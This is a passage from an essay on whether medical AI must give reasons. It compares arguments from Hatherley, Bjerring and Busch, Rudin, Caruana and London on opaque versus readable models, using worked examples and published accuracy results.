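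Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also cite interviews that Carrie Cai and colleagues conducted with pathologists. Some wanted a system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions of an image, which they would then judge for themselves, and one of these said "it doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and colleagues infer that such users may care more about understanding why the system picked a region than about its accuracy. But the remark could equally support the opposite conclusion, because a pathologist who will examine the region anyway may not need to know why the system picked it.

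In this version of the argument, reasons matter because they are useful, not because anyone is owed them. If trials showed that patients did better when their doctors used an opaque model, the argument would support using that model. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept this. They reject only the rule that accuracy should always come first, and they don't call opaque systems unacceptable.

### The argument from the patient's values

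Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, come closer to describing a debt. They begin by granting AI a great deal. They assume that medical systems will one day be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than any doctor. A doctor would then normally be obliged to follow them, just as a general practitioner should accept a specialist's reading of a scan. The trouble, they argue, is that this obligation conflicts with patient-centred medicine, the ideal that doctor and patient decide together on the basis of shared information:

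1. A patient makes an informed decision only if she can understand the medical information behind a recommendation and weigh it against her own goals.
2. For this, her doctor must be able to explain why the system recommends one thing over another.
3. A doctor who follows an opaque system cannot explain this.
4. So the more doctors follow such systems, the less patients can make informed decisions.

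Bjerring and Busch accept that when an opaque system's recommendation clashes with a patient's values, she and her doctor can discuss this and choose something else. Their objection is that the doctor can't tell her what the recommendation is based on. In their example, a network estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only reply that the system is very reliable. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far ahead of chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Mary would much prefer hormone treatment. Her doctor can go through the side effects of each option with her, but he can't tell her why the one she wants ranks so low.

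Even if Mary knows the chances of success and the side effects, she needs the reason for the ranking to tell whether her own preferences should count against it. Hormone treatment might rank low because many women in the data gave it up when the side effects became unpleasant. Mary might be willing to put up with them, and it could then be reasonable for her to choose it. But if it ranks low because her type of tumour doesn't respond to hormones, her willingness makes no difference. The ranking would be the same in both cases.

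This supports step 2, but only for some decisions. A patient who would choose surgery whatever the explanation loses little without one. Bjerring and Busch recognise that patients differ in how much they want to take part in decisions. They also describe Mary's case as extreme, because nobody in the medical community can even guess at the reasons for the network's output, and many real systems will be less opaque. They resist the comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown, arguing that a doctor can at least tell the patient about the people who took part in the trials.

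Unlike Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument, this one would still hold if outcomes improved. Even if women who followed the network lived longer, Mary would still have made a life-altering choice without understanding what it was based on. This doesn't mean doctors should do without the network, since some patients would gladly give up an explanation for a better chance of survival. Bjerring and Busch present a conflict between two values in medicine and deliberately leave open which should take priority.

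### The argument from consent

Informed consent may require something more modest, namely telling the patient that the grounds for a recommendation are unknown. On a common account of consent, a doctor must tell a patient the facts that would matter to her choice. The argument is then short:

1. A patient's consent is informed only if her doctor has told her the facts that would matter to her choice.
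2. It would matter to her that nobody can say why the system produced its result.
3. So her doctor must tell her this.

Bjerring and Busch don't make this argument, but they sketch what Mary's doctor could honestly tell her. The doctor could say that the system has analysed data on a vast number of people who resemble her and found that she is in significant danger, but that the doctor doesn't understand how or why. They doubt that this is even minimally informative. It is certainly a poor explanation, but it has some value as a disclosure. Mary learns that a second doctor won't be able to explain the result either, and she may decide to ask for a conventional test first. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, whom Bjerring and Busch cite, argue that patients have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. A patient can't use such a right if nobody tells her that AI is involved.

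It is less clear that the missing reasons would matter to most patients. People rarely ask how a laboratory analyses their blood, and their doctors may not know. Bjerring and Busch argue that the cases differ because some expert could explain the blood test if asked, while no expert can explain the output of an opaque network. Surveys could show whether patients care about that difference. In any case, a doctor can meet this duty with a sentence or two and still use the opaque system, so the argument from consent can't rule such systems out.

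### A healthy patient with a high score

Suppose a 22-year-old woman who is otherwise well sees her doctor because she sleeps badly. The hospital runs a system like Deep Patient, which flags her as at high risk of a schizophrenia diagnosis within a year. Suppose also that one in nine people it flags for schizophrenia later receive the diagnosis, which is roughly what Deep Patient's average results would imply if it caught half of all cases. She probably won't receive the diagnosis, but her risk is still far higher than that of most people her age.

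Her doctor looks through her file and finds three things that might have raised the score:

- An aunt has schizophrenia. The doctor already knew this and had taken it into account.
- She has taken low doses of quetiapine, an antipsychotic that some doctors prescribe for sleep. If this raised the score, the alarm may well be false.
- A colleague noted last year that she had stopped seeing her friends. This could be an early symptom.

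He can't tell which of them mattered, or whether the score came from something else. But he can ask her whether she hears voices or feels that people are watching her, refer her to a psychiatrist, and see her again in a month. He doesn't need the system's reasons for any of this, because he will get his own from the examination. He would be using the system much as some of Cai's pathologists wanted to use theirs, as a guide to where to look.

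It would be different if he proposed an antipsychotic as a precaution. Such drugs can cause weight gain and drowsiness, and no blood test or scan can confirm that a person without symptoms will develop schizophrenia. If the psychiatrist found nothing, the score would be the only reason for treatment, and nobody could say what it was based on.

The patient will want to know why the system flagged her, partly to learn what she can do about it. If heavy cannabis use raised her score, giving it up might help, but she can't change her family history. Even a perfect list of what raised the score would not show which items cause the illness. She can weigh a one-in-nine risk against a drug's side effects, but without knowing why she was flagged, she can't judge whether that figure is right for her. If the score depended mainly on quetiapine that she took for sleep, her real risk is probably much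 lower.

Consent is an issue both when the patient is told her risk and when she is offered treatment. She came about her sleep, and nobody asked whether she wanted an estimate of her risk of a serious mental illness. Once she has heard it, she can't go back to not knowing. If the doctor then suggests a drug, he should tell her that most people with such a score do not fall ill and that nobody knows why hers is high. She might reasonably turn down the drug but accept the appointment with the psychiatrist. The case for reasons is therefore strongest where the proposed treatment could do harm and nobody can check the prediction independently.

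### "Ersatz understanding"

One way to give doctors reasons for an opaque model's score is to run a second program that produces a post hoc explanation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in Science in 2021 by Babic, Gerke and colleagues, argues against relying on this method. The second program typically finds a simple formula that approximates the opaque model's predictions. The formula is fitted to those predictions rather than to what happened to patients, and the opaque model still makes the predictions. The formula therefore need not show how the model reached its score. Doctors who read the explanation may gain only what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the model works.

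The earlier toy network, with its inputs for high blood pressure (B) and a drug for it (D), can show how this happens. It gives a score of 1 to patients with exactly one of the two, and 0 to everyone else. Suppose that everyone in the hospital who takes the drug has high blood pressure. A program that looks for a simple formula will find B − D:

| Patient | Network's score | B − D |
|---|---|---|
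| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure, no drug | 1 | 1 |
| High blood pressure and drug | 0 | 0 |
| Drug, no high blood pressure | 1 | −1 |

The formula is right about every patient the hospital has seen, and it makes medical sense because high blood pressure raises the risk and the drug lowers it. Then a patient arrives who takes the drug for another heart condition. Her doctor expects the lowest score of all, based on the formula, but the network gives her the highest.

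Babic and colleagues also object that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to turn explanations into stories that fit what they already believe and become overconfident. If regulators allowed only models that a simple formula can approximate well, they add, developers might have to give up some of the most accurate ones, especially for images and genetic data. They would rather have regulators examine how a system performs when its users work with it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

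Babic and colleagues argue against a legal requirement for post hoc explanations, but they accept that reasons are sometimes owed. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want a readable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because the procedure has to be fair. For diagnosis and treatment they generally put accuracy first. Bjerring and Busch could ask why a patient competing for a machine has a stronger claim to reasons than Mary, who is deciding whether to have both breasts removed. Babic and colleagues' argument is about fairness between patients, and it does not address what Mary needs in order to decide for herself.

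### Can an approximate explanation still help?

Hatherley and two co-authors replied to this criticism in 2025. Hatherley and one of the co-authors, Bjerring, had helped make the earlier arguments for giving reasons. The three concede that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that such explanations can still improve doctors' working knowledge of a system, the combined accuracy of doctor and system, and doctors' ability to justify their decisions.

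Hatherley and colleagues cite direct evidence for the claim about accuracy. In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also had heat maps, and they were better at following the AI's correct predictions and overruling its wrong ones. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made people's decisions with AI worse. They claim only that explanations can help under some conditions, and say that researchers need to find out which.

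On working knowledge, Hatherley and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. The formula B − D would let a doctor do this for three of the four kinds of patient. They also claim that such a doctor has some causal understanding of the system and can better decide how much weight to give its output. They argue for this rather than test it, citing the philosopher Páez's remark that scientists learn from models and idealisations that are literally false. That is true, but a physicist who ignores air resistance knows that the result won't hold for a feather, whereas a doctor can't tell from B − D that it fails for the fourth kind of patient.

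The reply about justification is supported only by argument. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post hoc explanations with information about who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how reliable it has been. A doctor could use this combination to defend a decision. But most of the support seems to come from the added information, which would be equally available without a post hoc explanation.

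They also point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they actually reached their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. Swartout's consultant suggests an answer. A specialist defends her advice by appealing to medical principles, and another doctor can check whether those principles support it, however she arrived at it. A heat map gives that doctor no principle to check. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard had made a similar point in 2022, writing that explaining how a system reached a judgement doesn't show that the judgement is good.

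In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues concede to their critics that an unfaithful explanation of a model is a poor guide to what the model will do. They compare it to the explanation given by a manager who turns down a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own position. A lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but he would still say no if the money appeared.

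The effect of an explanation therefore depends on how the doctor uses it. Suppose a post hoc method identifies quetiapine as the main reason for the 22-year-old's high score. Her doctor confirms from the notes that she took it for sleep, and so he might dismiss the alarm. If the score actually rose because she had stopped seeing her friends, he would be ignoring a real warning. If he had treated quetiapine only as one more thing to look into, and still sent her to the psychiatrist, the mistaken explanation would have done her little harm.

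## The view that only readable models should be used

An inaccurate explanation of an opaque model can mislead a doctor who believes it. To avoid that risk, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build readable models for decisions with serious consequences, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She also claims that they usually lose no accuracy by doing so. If she is right, hospitals rarely have to choose between giving reasons and making accurate predictions.

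### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin's main argument against post hoc explanations would apply however good the methods became:

1. A post hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first.
2. If it matched the first model for every possible patient, a hospital could use it instead and discard the original.
3. So if the hospital still needs the original, the explanation must be wrong about some patients.

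For example, the formula B − D matched the toy network for high blood pressure (B) and a drug for it (D) for three of the four kinds of patient. The formula B + D − 2BD, where BD is 1 only for a patient who has both, matches the network for all four, so anyone who has this second formula no longer needs the network.

Two models can also make the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

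She also argues that if an explanation is wrong for one case in ten, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That is too strong, because readable models are also wrong about some patients, and doctors can still rely on them if they know how often. The difficulty is that a doctor usually can't tell which explanations are wrong.

Step 1 also leaves out explanations that are partial but true. The statement "Without the drug, this patient's score would have been 1 instead of 0" is correct for a patient who has high blood pressure and takes the drug, and it doesn't imitate the whole network. Rudin considers such statements insufficient because they don't help a doctor who knows something that isn't in the file. With a readable model, the doctor can see whether family history is among the inputs and how much it adds, so she knows whether to adjust the estimate.

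Rudin's proposed rules are milder than her title. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are, a comparison that is missing for Deep Patient.

### One curve for each input

CHADS2 is readable because it adds up points, but it treats a patient of 76 and a patient of 96 alike. A generalised additive model also adds up contributions, but it uses a curve for each input instead of a fixed number of points. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. If p is the probability of death, the model is:

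log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, each x is an input such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve the computer learns from past cases. Logistic regression, a much older method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

An average risk of about 10% corresponds to a β₀ of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds 1 or more. For an 86-year-old patient with that temperature whose other inputs add nothing, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. Her doctor can read each input's contribution off a graph.

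The effect of one input sometimes depends on another, and a sum of single curves can't represent this. The model can therefore include terms for pairs of inputs, written f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a person can view as a coloured grid. The −2BD in the formula for the toy network is one such term. The pneumonia model includes a term for age and cancer, because risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but is highest in the youngest patients among those with cancer. The computer first builds the best model it can from single curves, then ranks all possible pairs by how much they would improve it and keeps the most useful ones.

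### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method the researchers tried. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

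The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment. A network would then rate them as low-risk and recommend against admitting them. The researchers therefore rejected the networks and used logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

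Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with an additive model of 46 single inputs and 10 pairs of inputs. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its asthma graph showed this clearly. They write that an expert can edit the model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk.

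Suppose the 86-year-old with the high fever also has asthma, and that the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure). Her total falls from −0.85 to −1.15, and her estimated risk falls from 30% to 24%. Setting the term to zero brings her estimate back to 30%. It changes nothing for patients without asthma, apart from a small shift in the average. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could work less well, because correlated inputs such as wheezing might take over some of its effect.

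The graphs also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently treated these as normal and entered them as 0.

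Setting the asthma term to zero probably makes the model slightly less accurate on the test patients, because those with asthma had also received intensive care. The version that keeps the term would then score higher on old records, even though it is dangerous to use for admissions. In a talk on this case, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with excellent data and an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use on patients unless a human expert could understand and edit it first. This is stricter than Rudin's proposed rules, which would allow an opaque model if it outperformed every readable one.

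### London's reply

Alex John London, the philosopher who called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, draws a different lesson from the asthma case. He argues that the model was correct about what its data could show, which is who is likely to die under the care patients normally receive. Patients with asthma do have a lower risk under that care. A hospital could use such a model to find patients who need more than standard treatment. The rule is wrong only when used to predict who would die if doctors sent them home.

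London adds that this problem extends beyond asthma, because every patient's outcome in the data partly reflects the treatment doctors gave. His remedy is to work out which questions a set of data can answer, test the model on exactly that use, and forbid other uses. He also thinks readable models carry their own danger, because people may mistake a plausible association for a cause and act on it.

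London is right that the model did not miscalculate, but the 1990s project wanted to decide whom to admit, so by his own standard it should not have used the unedited model. The disagreement is about how the researchers could have discovered the problem. Someone who thought carefully about the data could have predicted that treatment would distort the results, though not necessarily for which patients. The readable rule revealed one such group, and the graphs later suggested two more. London suggests that even a simple system would have learned the danger of asthma if the data had included each patient's treatment. But the data would also have needed enough asthma patients who did not go to intensive care, and doctors usually sent asthma patients there.

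His wider point still counts against relying on readability alone. People noticed the asthma rule because it had the wrong sign. Suppose another illness triples the risk of death if untreated, but raises it by only half in the data because doctors treat it aggressively. The graph would slope upwards, as doctors would expect, so nobody would think of editing it. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against reading the graphs as showing causes. To know how such patients would do at home, a hospital would need evidence about patients treated at home.

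### Does readability cost accuracy?

London describes Caruana and colleagues as preferring less accurate but more transparent models. That is true of the choice made in the 1990s, but not of the 2015 model. The table gives the AUCs that Caruana and colleagues report for predicting pneumonia deaths and, in a second task, which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
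|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and about the same as LogitBoost on readmission. Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this table, but they say the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients. That would put the networks at about 0.86, roughly level with the additive model. The differences are small, and the table has no margins of error.

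Rudin suggests why a readable model might so often be as accurate as an opaque one. Many datasets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Dusenberry and colleagues found that a network's estimate for a patient can change with the random seed, though its overall accuracy hardly does. This fits the claim that different models can be about equally accurate, but it doesn't show that any of them is simple. Rudin presents the existence of a simple model as likely rather than proven, and notes that it may be hard to find.

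She also argues that comparisons on fixed data understate the value of readability. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. The heart rates recorded as 0 are the kind of mistake she means. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly call for a shift from the debate about models to the quality of data in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*.

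The broadest medical evidence comes from *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). The review covered 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that compared logistic regression with machine learning on the same clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons judged to be at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. The margin of error was fairly wide. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, the average for machine learning could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.83. The other 137 comparisons had flaws such as unclear or faulty validation, or gave the two methods different inputs. In those, machine learning did better, by the equivalent of a rise from 0.80 to about 0.85.

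This supports Rudin for a particular kind of problem. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 possible inputs. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded predictions from individual images and from very large sets of measurements, such as genetic data. Only 3 of the 26 studies with neural networks clearly used more than one hidden layer, so the review offers little evidence about deep learning. Christodoulou and colleagues also counted single decision trees as machine learning, although a small tree is readable, and single trees did worse than the other machine learning methods.

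Other comparisons are less favourable to logistic regression. *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods* cites a study by Couronné and colleagues in which random forests beat logistic regression by an average of 0.041 in AUC across 243 datasets. But logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models because it fits only straight lines, and Caruana and colleagues improved on it by fitting curves.

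### Newer results on tables of data

The current version of Caruana's method is the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as an additive model developed at Microsoft Research. Researchers often compare it with XGBoost and LightGBM, two opaque methods that build many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares the three on 40 datasets, not all of them medical. The explainable boosting machine had a mean AUC of 0.919, and the two opaque methods each had 0.917. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001.

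The same study tested two models designed to be compact, and their mean AUCs were 0.008 and 0.014 below the best. So keeping a model short reduced accuracy a little here, while restricting it to readable curves had almost no effect.

Results for single diseases and hospitals vary. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults on HIV treatment, logistic regression was the best of the main models, though the others came close. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026), a readable score for predicting falls in hospital had an AUC of 0.91, and XGBoost had 0.94. Under Rudin's stricter rule, the hospital could use XGBoost unless someone built a better readable model.

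A hospital can also follow Rudin's argument by deriving a simple model from an opaque one and using only the simple one. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) tries this for heart transplants. A nomogram is a chart that shows a doctor how much each input contributes to a prediction. Additive models trained directly on the data for comparison predicted poorly, with AUCs of only about 0.65 on 9,255 other patients, even though doctors could read every curve in them.

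### Whole hospital records

The accuracy lost by using only readable models is harder to measure when the alternative, like Deep Patient, uses a patient's whole file. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) used deep learning to predict deaths at two hospitals, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93. A logistic regression scored 0.85 and 0.86. At the same sensitivity, doctors using the deep learning system would have to check about half as many patients for each death it correctly predicted. But the logistic regression had only 28 inputs, while the deep learning system had the entire record, which averaged 137,882 pieces of data per patient at admission. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra information and how much from the opaque model.

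Researchers have since tested several methods on a shared set of hospital records called EHRSHOT. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists average AUCs for two groups of predictions.

| Model | Patient outcomes, such as readmission | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Large network trained in advance on many records (CLMBR) | 0.824 | 0.707 |
| Boosted trees | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.751 | 0.684 |
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.749 |

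The large network was far ahead on outcomes, but logistic regression had the best average on new diagnoses, the task that Deep Patient was built for. Results on new diagnoses varied widely by disease. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.758 for coeliac disease, compared with 0.557 for the network, but it was behind on heart attacks. Boosted trees did better than logistic regression on new diagnoses when scored on a measure that depends on precision, which matters for rare diseases.

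Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, used the same records to compare methods that count events in a patient's file with a newer approach in which language models summarise the file in words. The wins were largely split between the two. Gao and colleagues recommend the counting methods partly for their interpretability. However, nobody can follow how one of these methods, LightGBM, combines its inputs across hundreds of decision trees, although the inputs do have names, unlike Deep Patient's feature 212.

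The largest networks have moved further ahead on some tasks. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a network with 2.4 billion weights predicted liver cancer with an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.743 for LightGBM. The gap was much smaller for breast cancer, 0.933 against 0.899. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that large networks predicted cancer three years ahead better than XGBoost did one year ahead. Both papers compare networks with boosted trees, which are also opaque. But if additive models only match boosted trees on whole records, as they do on smaller tables, they would be well behind the largest networks for some cancers.

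### How much can a person read?

Even a model designed to be readable may become too large for people to read. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about five to nine items at once. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which an expert could study in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so for each patient they show only the few that add most to the risk.

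One patient had a 93% estimated risk of returning within 30 days. Her six largest terms were all drugs, including several for cancer and one for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. Together they added 1.54 to the log odds, multiplying the odds by about 4.7. A doctor would quickly recognise a patient having aggressive cancer treatment. Unlike a post hoc explanation, the list shows actual terms in the sum, so it is faithful for the terms it includes. But nobody is likely to check 4,000 graphs for another asthma rule, and checking for such rules was the reason for choosing a readable model in the 1990s.

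Developers can limit the size of a model from the start. Rudin describes methods that search for the model with the lowest value of:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. One such method produced a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items. But Rudin says COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so this example shows that a secret model can be needlessly long and is little evidence of what deep learning can add. A similar method, which produces points scores like CHADS2, helped one of Rudin's collaborators, who had spent months trying to build a score by hand.

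### Images

None of this carries over directly to scans, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. A curve showing how risk changes with one pixel's brightness would be useless to a radiologist. Rudin accepts that deep learning has made major gains on images and that readability is harder to define for them. She proposes building networks whose reasoning people can follow, even if they can't follow every calculation.

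She describes a prototype network, which stores small patches of its training images as typical examples of each class. It measures how closely parts of a new image resemble the stored patches, multiplies each similarity by a fixed weight, and adds the results. Suppose part of a mammogram has a similarity of 0.8 to a patch from a jagged tumour, which has a weight of 2, and a similarity of 0.3 to a patch from a harmless cyst, which has a weight of −1. The score for cancer is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. A radiologist can look at both patches and judge whether the resemblance is real.

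A concept-based network uses named findings instead of patches. Its first part estimates whether the scan shows findings such as a jagged edge or calcium deposits, and its second part combines these estimates into a score with a simple formula. If the radiologist sees that the calcium estimate is wrong, she can correct it and get a new score.

Both designs are only partly readable. Their final step is a short sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities or detects the findings that go into it. A prototype network might match two image patches because the same scanner produced them, and a radiologist who saw two similar-looking tumours would not notice that the scanner caused the match.

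Rudin reported in 2018 that prototype networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks her colleagues had built them from. Her example was a network that identifies bird species. The bird example is weak support for a claim about medicine, because birdwatchers already know which features distinguish a sparrow from a jay. A concept-based network could not use the unknown tissue marker in Vedaldi's hypothetical mammograms, because nobody could label it in the training images. A prototype network might find the marker and display the right patch, but the radiologist would see only healthy-looking tissue.

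## The view that tested accuracy is enough

On some tasks, such as reading scans, the most accurate system may be opaque. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should be willing to use such a system if rigorous tests have shown that it works for that task. He accepts that experts in some fields can and should explain their decisions, but he thinks doctors rarely know enough about causes for an explanation to be a better guide than a test.

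### London's argument

An engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers understand most of the causes that matter, such as the loads on it and the strength of its materials. Swartout's demand that a medical program justify its advice by sound principles assumes that doctors are in a similar position. London denies this. His argument runs:

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why.
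2. Theories about why a treatment ought to work are often false, and doctors who relied on them have harmed patients.
3. So where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better reason to use something than a plausible explanation.
4. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, so opacity alone is no reason to reject a model.
5. A less accurate model misses more illness or leads to more needless tests and treatment.
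6. So a general preference for simpler models harms patients, unless there is good evidence that it also brings them some greater benefit.

London's examples for the first step include aspirin, which Zittrain also mentions, and lithium. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works.

For the second step, he cites three cases. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors also gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, because of a false theory about how the drugs acted. Finally, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the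 trial early because more people in the treated group were developing lung cancer and dying.

These cases show that a theory can't replace a test, but they leave open whether an explanation is useful alongside one. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice between validating and explaining a false dichotomy. The theory behind radical mastectomy was about cancer, whereas an explanation of a model identifies which features the model used. Such an explanation can be correct even if nobody understands the disease.

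London replies that a correct explanation of this kind may not help much. He cites a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital and treated a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. Knowing this might prompt a doctor to ask why someone ordered the test, but she still wouldn't know what the negative result indicates or how to keep the patient out of hospital.

On the fourth step, London notes that patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so doctors adjust for age, sex and other illnesses. It may be unclear what information they use or whether an equally qualified colleague would reach the same conclusion. He asks what definition of "interpretable" would include doctors but exclude networks. Both qualify if someone only has to produce a plausible rationale afterwards. If a person must be able to work through every calculation, neither qualifies, and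 nor does a simple type of model once it has enough terms.

London's earlier essay, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cites decades of work by Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and others, which found that algorithms often outperform clinicians at specific diagnoses and predictions. This is good evidence against relying on unaided judgement, but weaker evidence for trusting opaque models, because the algorithms in those studies were relatively simple. A hospital could respond to Meehl's findings by adopting a points score instead of an opaque model.

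From the last two steps, London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice", his best-known phrase. He makes an exception where a simpler model has compensating benefits. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that doctors may act more often on a model they understand, which could be such a benefit. But London wants "concrete assurance" of the benefit, and they mostly give reasons to expect it.

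### The conditions

London would let doctors rely on an opaque system only for uses that researchers have validated. He wants regulators and developers to do the following:

- State the task for which a system has passed its tests, as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, and discourage other likely uses.
- Check that the data can support that task, as he argued in reply to the asthma case.
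- Test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, and find out where its accuracy breaks down.
- Before adoption, compare it with current care in prospective trials that measure outcomes important to patients. If doctors perform the same task, compare it with them too.
- After adoption, keep auditing its accuracy as medical practice changes.

These conditions require more than accuracy, and few models meet them. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation.

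### Belief without understanding

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use a theory called computational reliabilism to argue that passing tests can justify a belief even when nobody can give reasons for it. Under this theory, a doctor may believe a system's result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she can't follow that process. In their example, staff may believe that a program has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy because the program is reliable.

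The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable system got the earlier ones right by luck)

Suppose two programs have each chosen the right dose for three patients. One is right 95% of the time, and the other picks at random from four doses. The second has a 1 in 64 chance of getting three in a row right, so a hospital may not be able to tell from the record alone which program it has. The first program has a 95% chance of choosing the right dose for the next patient, and the second has a 25% chance.

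Durán and Jongsma therefore list four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable, which Durán and a co-author, Formanek, had devised for computer simulations:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with data from the world.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how someone built it.
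- Track record: they look at how earlier systems and methods of this kind have succeeded or failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists evaluate the system and its results.

They also argue that explanation programs can't remove the need for such evidence. If a second program describes how the first one works, a doctor needs a reason to believe the description, and a third program that explained the second would have the same problem. This is a good argument against taking a heat map on trust, but it doesn't apply to CHADS2, which has no second program. Durán and Jongsma claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they also write that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that these two statements are hard to reconcile.

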